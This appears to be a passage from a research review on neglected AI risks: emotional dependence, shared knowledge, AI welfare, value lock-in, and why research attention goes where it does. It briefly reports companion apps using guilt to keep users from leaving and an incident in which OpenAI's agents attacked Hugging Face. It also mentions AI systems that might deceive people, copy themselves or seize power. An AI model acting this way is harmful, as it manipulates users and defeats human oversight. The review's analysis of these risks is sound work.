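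### Emotional dependence

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest of these trials of emotional dependence, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made several versions of one AI model, some warm and designed to encourage a relationship, others cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and asked them to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

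On 100-point scales, people who used the warm versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones, and wanted future AI companionship about six points more. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth.

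About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that giving people warm AI instead of cold AI leads to one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users. Among 100 million users, that would be more than four million people. Most would be far from addicted, but a study of the general population could easily miss serious harm to a few vulnerable users.

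Other studies link heavy use to worse outcomes, but they can't show which causes which. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who talked to it longer became lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led some to talk more.

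*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being, but the estimated effects were only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. The study measured time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw from their friends rather than the reverse.

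The word "addiction" may be too strong for most users of AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomised trial of 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. But it also cites an audit of six companion apps in which five responded to goodbyes with tactics to keep users from leaving, such as making them feel guilty.

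Psychologists, doctors and education researchers already study these problems, and staff from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute worked on two of the trials. Chinese agencies have also announced provisional measures that include time limits and reminders for users of human-like AI. The total effort is therefore far greater than a count of ten conference papers suggests, but in few studies do researchers follow the same people for long or compare safer designs.

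A useful next trial would give some people an ordinary assistant and others one that offers hints or suggests breaks, then test both groups months later. Researchers know how to run such a trial, and the cost is modest. Liu and colleagues paid their participants about $3,900 in total. Paying 2,000 people $500 each for a year's participation would cost $1 million, plus staff and computing. Companies have little reason to fund it, because a product that sends users away may earn less.

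The average harm found so far is small, but Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, so the total harm could be large. Long trials that test whether AI use leads to lost skill and dependence therefore get too little attention, even though the evidence doesn't show that either harm is on the scale of a pandemic or a dictatorship.

### The loss of shared knowledge

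Convincing fake recordings can deprive the public of a means of settling what happened. When a recording appears to show a minister taking a bribe, an innocent minister may lose office because voters believe a fake, or a guilty one may stay because voters have learned to distrust every recording.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make both mistakes easier. Organisations spend perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so persuasive AI would have plenty of buyers. People who know that a machine can argue for anything may also stop listening to good arguments, and important discoveries might then have no effect on policy. Their historical examples include the belief in witches, which led to tens of thousands of executions. This example shows how much damage a false belief can do, but because the belief spread without AI, it is weak evidence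 of how much AI would add.

More than a fifth of the Delphi panel named loss of a shared reality among their greatest concerns, yet fewer than three in a thousand of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified were mainly about misinformation and public discourse. But Chalkidis and Søgaard found that information problems were among the most popular safety topics at AI conferences. The findings differ partly because they included research on factuality, or whether a model's statements are true.

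A model can do well on a factuality test while shared knowledge gets worse. For example, supporters of two political parties might each trust a different accurate model and reject anything the other model produces. Testing more answers from either model wouldn't reveal this problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably improve people's reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also expect customers to choose honest models over dishonest ones.

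Neither point is conclusive. An AI that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found warm models more likeable, even though those models were no more helpful, so customers may reward charm as well as honesty. However, people are often stubborn about politics, which limits what both propaganda and good advice can achieve.

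Journalists, election officials and political scientists, among others outside AI research, already work on this problem. The EU code also requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation. Paying for more of the same fact-checks would probably achieve little. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the main obstacle is a lack of trust in the organisations that publish them, and suggest AI fact-checkers and forecasters that earn trust through a public record of accuracy.

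Nobody could yet tell whether such tools had repaired shared knowledge. Researchers might start by asking the same people every year about basic facts, such as whether unemployment had risen, and about which sources could change their minds. Even then, it would be difficult to separate AI's influence from that of politicians and social media. False information as a whole isn't neglected, but measuring its effect on what a society can agree on probably is. That is a reason to fund surveys and small trials of new tools before a large programme.

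### Mistreatment of AI systems

An AI system would have interests if things could go well or badly for it, for example because it could feel pain. Nobody knows whether any present or future system has interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that companies will create enormous numbers of AI systems before anyone finds out, and that the law will treat these systems as property. They compare this to factory farming, in which people bred chickens for productivity and the birds had no say.

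An AI system's behaviour may be poor evidence of whether it has feelings. Companies that sell AI companions gain by making them act as if they have feelings, while those that sell office assistants gain by training them to deny having any or to say that they enjoy serving people. Leaving the question to a more capable AI might not help if its developer had trained it to give a convenient answer.

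Public opinion about AI consciousness can shift without new evidence. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm AI for four weeks rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious than people who used a cold one. Their belief that AI actually is conscious was about five points higher, a difference that did not appear after a single conversation. The warm and cold versions were the same model with one adjustment, so a company's choice of personality could influence whether voters support rights for AI.

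The severity of AI suffering is even harder to estimate than that of other risks. Suppose a company runs 100 million copies of a model, and there is a 0.1% chance that the model can suffer. The expected number of suffering beings is 100,000 if every copy counts as a separate being, but 0.001 if identical copies count as one. No experiment can show which way of counting is right, which helps explain why the Delphi panel couldn't rate this risk consistently.

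Few people outside philosophy work on the welfare of AI systems, and Silva and Oduro counted only one conference paper on it. Anthropic has a research programme on the subject and lets some Claude models end conversations in rare cases. Chalkidis and Søgaard object that companies give AI systems this protection but do nothing similar for people who can't stop using them.

The strongest objection is that sympathy for machines could hurt people. It would be easier for AI systems to gain power if they could own property and make contracts, and rules against distressing them might prevent useful safety tests. If each copy had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would control elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some rights might make AI systems less likely to deceive people or seize power, because the systems could pursue their aims openly. They don't propose granting as many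 rights as possible, and they think the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable.

Some precautions don't require deciding which systems are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for instance, that any AI system that can feel should be able to express its interests accurately and refuse a task for a good reason. A developer could apply the first suggestion by not training any model to give a fixed answer about its feelings. This would have little downside if the systems felt nothing, but it wouldn't reveal whether they did.

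Even without an agreed test, a small research field is justified because laws and business habits may be hard to change once companies depend on them. Much larger spending would be hard to defend without such a test, since nobody has shown how it would answer the basic question.

### Lasting values and claims in space

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so established that later generations can't change it. Religious and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their founding texts exactly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a regime run by loyal AI could last in a similar way, because every copy of the AI would keep the same values.

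This can happen without a coup. Suppose two countries sign a peace treaty and give AI systems control of their armies, with instructions to enforce the treaty forever. The arrangement may prevent a war, but if both countries later find that one clause causes terrible harm, neither can remove it. A world government with a written constitution and AI to enforce it could create the same problem for the whole world.

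A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by expanding into space. Energy and some scarce materials are far more plentiful beyond Earth, so the first country to get there with self-building factories could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and remains powerful largely because of that land. They also think a star system might be easier for settlers to defend than for newcomers to capture, in which case the first claims to other stars could last indefinitely.

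The evidence is mostly physical calculations and historical comparisons. The calculations suggest that sending small probes to other stars would take little energy compared with the Sun's output. They don't show that anyone will soon build a probe that can start a civilisation when it arrives. The whole argument requires very rapid progress in AI and robotics, a first mover that keeps its lead, and claims that nobody can overturn later.

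The case for starting early is stronger for space law than for settling other stars. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so new rules for mining asteroids could still apply when much larger claims become possible. They suggest requiring United Nations approval for claims once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's, and broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System.

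A treaty may not restrain a country that has become much stronger than all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a clear rule would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could, but this works only if those countries notice the violation early and are willing to act. A permanent treaty could also lock in the values of the people who wrote it. A temporary ban on claims or interstellar missions, with a fixed review date, would be safer than trying to divide the Solar System now.

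Few specialists work on space governance, and fewer consider what rapid AI progress would mean for it. A handful of lawyers who understand both subjects could draft clauses and explain them to negotiators, though the value of this work depends on finishing it before governments settle the rules. The case for this work doesn't justify a large research programme on interstellar settlement, because nobody can say how much most of that research would change the outcome.

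Value lock-in more broadly is harder to treat as a separate field because much of the useful work, such as keeping military AI under divided command, is also work against power grabs. Counting it twice would exaggerate the gap. The remaining work is to ensure that even agreements everyone welcomes include a way out.

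## Why do some threats attract attention while others do not?

Researchers know how to measure lost skills and emotional dependence, yet hardly any AI conference papers deal with either. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for gaps like this: legal duties, commercial incentives, how tangible a harm is, how easily researchers can make progress on it, and the AI industry's influence on universities. The list is their judgement, and they didn't test it. Company documents, conference papers and grant records support some of the five reasons much better than others. These sources also suggest causes outside the list, including the small number of donors, how people enter research, and disasters.

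### Legal duties and commercial incentives

Companies risk fines or losing a market if they break the law, so Chalkidis and Søgaard expect them to deal first with harms that laws cover. Their search of companies' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 supports this for discrimination and hate speech, which appear from the start. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list, but European rules led it to include manipulation in its documents again in 2026.

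The law explains much less of the attention that weapons receive. Companies began setting thresholds for biological and chemical weapons voluntarily, and legislators later borrowed from those policies. The law also poorly explains how much attention privacy receives. Many countries regulate privacy heavily, but privacy and security together make up only 3% of the risks that developers mention on Hugging Face.

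Commercial incentives explain more of the difference in attention. Customers notice when a model invents a fact or insults them, so reducing errors and abuse makes the product easier to sell, whereas reducing users' dependence on it may not. The same explanation applies to unemployment, because replacing labour is part of what AI companies sell.

But companies still have a good deal of choice despite these incentives. OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products to similar customers, yet in 2025 they made opposite decisions about whether to track manipulation. Anthropic studies the welfare of AI systems, though probably few of its customers have asked it to.

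An essay in Undark gives a more cynical account, in which AI companies warn about hypothetical threats because this requires less sacrifice than dealing with the harms their products cause now. That may explain some speeches, but it explains safety frameworks less well, since these commit companies to expensive tests and sometimes to halting development.

### Harms that people can see or score

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that harms attract more work when people can easily identify them, but their own findings don't fit this very well. They say false statements are harder to identify than violent or sexual content, because checking a disputed claim can take elaborate research. Yet they found many more conference papers on information problems than on violent, sexual or illegal content. The commercial value of accurate answers may have outweighed the difficulty of checking them.

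Some harms, such as superintelligence, are easy to picture but hard for researchers to score. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories about superintelligence in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make it easy to discuss but don't show that it is the greatest risk. Biological weapons are just as vivid, but only one of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted was mainly about them.

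News coverage can favour harms that are vivid but small. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends software to flag incidents that the media over-report, such as viral cases of low severity. An agency that set priorities by counting news stories, without correcting for over-reporting, might investigate an embarrassing chatbot answer that hurt nobody.

Governments often notice a problem when a number they already track changes suddenly. *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, takes this idea from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose examples include deaths, costs and disease rates. The idea helps explain why officials pay attention to unemployment even though AI safety researchers mostly don't. Statistics offices publish an unemployment rate every month, but they have no comparable measure of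 how well adults reason without AI.

### Work that is easy to publish

Academics need publications, so they have a reason to choose projects they can finish. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of safety papers study people, and even fewer examine systems already in use. A researcher with a model and a test set can get results without recruiting anyone, but finding out whether AI erodes people's skills requires studying people.

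Paying participants can't be the main obstacle, since Liu and colleagues spent so little on it in their experiments on lost skills. Training may matter more, because few computer scientists learn to run experiments on people. Researchers also don't simply pick easy problems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is very hard for large models, but it is the most common subject of safety papers. It does offer many small results that researchers can publish.

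This cause doesn't always lead to a bad division of effort. If a problem is easy in the sense that more work on it would prevent more harm, people should work on it first. Effort is poorly divided when it goes to a subject that yields many papers that do little to protect anyone.

### Industry's influence on universities

AI companies have more computing power than universities and can offer leading researchers much higher salaries. Chalkidis and Søgaard think that academics therefore spend much of their time checking or improving what companies have built, and adopt the companies' priorities as they do so.

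They also searched the papers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that welcomes critical work on AI. Information problems were the dominant safety topic there too. If industry influence were the main cause, a conference with so many critics of the industry would probably differ more from the others.

Industry influence also doesn't easily explain the attention given to biological weapons, a risk that companies test for extensively but academics have published little about. Chalkidis and Søgaard answer that outsiders often lack the necessary data and tests. That is plausible, but it means industry influence can explain academics' choices whether or not they study what companies study. A better test would compare the subjects researchers chose before and after they took company money.

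### A few donors

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If nobody on a small team knows much about labour economics, a good proposal on unemployment may wait even though no one has judged it poor. A single rule, such as Project Tailwind's filter for catastrophic risks, can also shape many new organisations.

Donors have much less influence over companies' own safety teams, government economists and most professors. Interpretability became a large field with few recorded grants. A lack of interest can also cause a lack of funding, because donors can't fund a subject if nobody applies to work on it. Longview Philanthropy tried to attract applicants by publishing a list of the work on power concentration that it wanted to support.

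The concentration of funding matters most for subjects that neither companies nor universities would otherwise pay for, such as AI-enabled coups. One more large donor with different interests could change such a field within a year.

### Fields with methods and mentors

A student who wants to study biased hiring software can find a supervisor, use existing data and submit the results to an established conference, while one who wants to study gradual disempowerment may have to invent a method and then find someone qualified to judge it. When the first student becomes a supervisor, the larger field grows further. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a similar pattern in research on toxic language, which attracted interest early and then gained data sets and tests that made further work easier.

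The present division of research may depend partly on what people happened to study first. But researchers can change direction quickly, as the rapid growth of safety research since 2023 shows.

Many of the people in these fields are also new to them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences. Only 22% of the 20,690 people who wrote them had written more than one, so the rest can't have had long careers in either subject at these conferences. This doesn't refute the explanation, because newcomers may depend heavily on ready-made methods. But it suggests that a good test set or a few paid supervisors could redirect a lot of people.

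### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists who have studied how shocks affect policy on floods, oil spills and terrorism call some of these shocks focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition by its co-author Thomas Birkland. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a particular place or group or reveals that it could, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

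Some of these events change the law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security around the world. School shootings attract intense attention but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive subjects, each side keeps promoting its own account of the problem.

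In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020. Only three, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, led to a fundamental change in flood policy. The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference, since a flood in 1910 killed 27 people and changed little, while the 1987 flood killed eight. Publicity doesn't explain it either, because neither newspapers nor parliament paid the 1987 flood unusual attention.

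Glaus and colleagues conclude that floods changed policy only when they caused severe damage and an organised group was already pressing for change. Before the 1868 flood, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had been linking floods to deforestation. They have good evidence that publicity was not the deciding factor, but weaker evidence that damage was not. The three floods that changed policy were also the three most expensive, so damage alone could explain the pattern.

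Comparisons between hazards provide further evidence for the role of organised groups. Birkland found that earthquake policy concentrates on prevention and hurricane policy on relief, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. He attributes the difference to the broader and more united group working on earthquakes. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) adds that groups often try to widen or contain an issue after a disaster. Industry lobbyists can contain an issue by spreading false information about the cost of a remedy, according to *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?*.

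The events of 2026 roughly fit this account. Attacks by people using AI tools brought new money and emergency measures for cyber defence, a field that already had agencies, security firms and standard advice. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led METR to propose independent investigations, but outsiders still need a company's permission to conduct them. The comparison is imperfect, because criminals using AI harmed many more organisations than OpenAI's agents did.

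*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", usually wouldn't persuade developers to slow down, although some people expect it would. Suppose a company would gain $50 billion by releasing a powerful system before its rival and nothing by coming second. It also expects to lose $10 billion from a possible disaster, whichever company goes first. If a warning shot raises that expected loss to $20 billion, both choices look $10 billion worse, and going first is still $50 billion better. A warning shot may even make a company hurry if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's.

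The result depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely. If a slower release would give both companies time to fix their systems, a higher expected loss would be a reason to wait. The model also allows for a warning shot that leads regulators to make companies pay for the damage they cause, which would change what each company gains by racing. This agrees with the research on other hazards, where a disaster had more effect when somebody had a remedy ready.

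Gradual harms have no such event. DeLeo and colleagues point out that new diseases usually get governments' attention as case numbers build up. COVID-19 dominated politics and the news even though it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. A slow loss of skills or influence would get attention this way only if figures showed it happening, and hardly anyone collects them. Sudden but permanent harms, such as a successful coup, may leave nobody able to act on what was learned.

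### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

If attention is limited, warnings about extinction might take it from people AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Its supporters say that spending money, talent and attention on unlikely disasters delays help for marginalised people. Some on the other side complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

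Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, a danger that could reach him is treated as a danger to everyone, while a danger to Black people is treated as a problem for one group. As an example, they cite an interview in which Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that other issues would not matter once everyone was extinct.

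Someone can hold Tegmark's view without valuing Black people less, since extinction would kill them too. But his conclusion depends on how likely extinction is and on whether the work he favours would prevent it. Measures meant to protect everyone also may not do so. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this published it as ethics research, so safety researchers could easily miss a fault in their own tools.

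Silva and Oduro also report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But they didn't count papers that mentioned only catastrophic risk, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. A paper about preventing a pandemic, for example, could fall outside the 11%.

The usual reply is that concern about both kinds of harm can grow together. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues for this view and says people should generally assume that claims of one concern distracting from the other are false. Conference papers give this view some support. While safety research was growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, slightly faster than the conferences as a whole. But ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, and by 2025 its share of papers at conferences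 outside the ethics field had fallen to 4.2%.

### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on the public. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Each person read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

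Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how reading headlines about existential risk changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for multiple comparisons.

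| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
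| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi said that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

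This is good evidence about how people react to a few headlines, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm, because they could give both a higher score.

### From public concern to budgets and laws

Legislators and donors have to choose which risks to address. A parliamentary committee with four days for AI can't spend three on extinction and three on discrimination, however worried voters are about both. *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change* describes this limit as the "problem load", meaning how crowded the political agenda is, and argues that it can decide whether a new problem gets attention. The Swiss floods and American school shootings show that how much attention an issue gets is a poor guide to whether policy changes. Grantmakers can set their priorities without consulting the public.

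Whether funding for one AI risk reduces funding for another depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who moves $10 million from fighting malaria to controlling AI systems takes nothing from work on biased hiring, but a ministry that moves the same sum within a fixed AI research budget may take money from that work. Most private AI safety money comes from donors who look for catastrophic risks, so much of it would probably not have gone to AI ethics.

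Critics have better evidence from public institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report* have both shifted their focus away from bias. But neither case shows that talk of extinction caused the shift. The institute turned towards crime and security, and the report changed partly to make room for a United Nations panel. The EU code shows that rules can cover both extreme risks and discrimination.

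Nobody seems to have measured directly whether attention to extreme risks reduces the legislative time or funding spent on addressing discrimination. Researchers could follow a group of legislatures or funders over several years and compare those that took up extreme risks with similar ones that didn't.

### How far apart the two research communities are

Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own fields. Roytburg and Miller found that this was true of 83% of collaborations among people with at least two papers. They also traced chains of co-authors between the two fields. Five or fewer steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

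Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results make the division between safety and ethics look less severe. Just over half of these authors counted as working on both subjects, although a single keyword from the other field was enough to qualify. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence has little to do with the division between the two fields.

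In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers write rather than whom they work with. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They checked 272 of the scores themselves. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 set the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 connected them substantively, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

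Open hostility is therefore rare in published research, though ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to contain it. The high rate of disengagement is also only weak evidence of neglect, because papers usually focus on one problem. Most papers on heart disease, for example, don't discuss cancer.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both try to explain how AI systems reach decisions, doubt that popular tests measure what they should, and want stronger governance. Their work overlaps most directly on values, where safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow human preferences and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Only ethics papers dealt much with people's ability to appeal against automated decisions, and only safety papers dealt much with AI systems that improve themselves.

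The separation weakens one version of the distraction argument. If few people move between the fields, a new grant for research on scheming AI will seldom take an established expert away from work on discrimination. The fields still compete for students, places at conferences and officials' time. Both fields can also neglect subjects that need knowledge from each. None of the 59 papers that connected the fields dealt with making models resist attacks, and only six of the 163 discussed whether many AI systems that are safe individually would be safe together.
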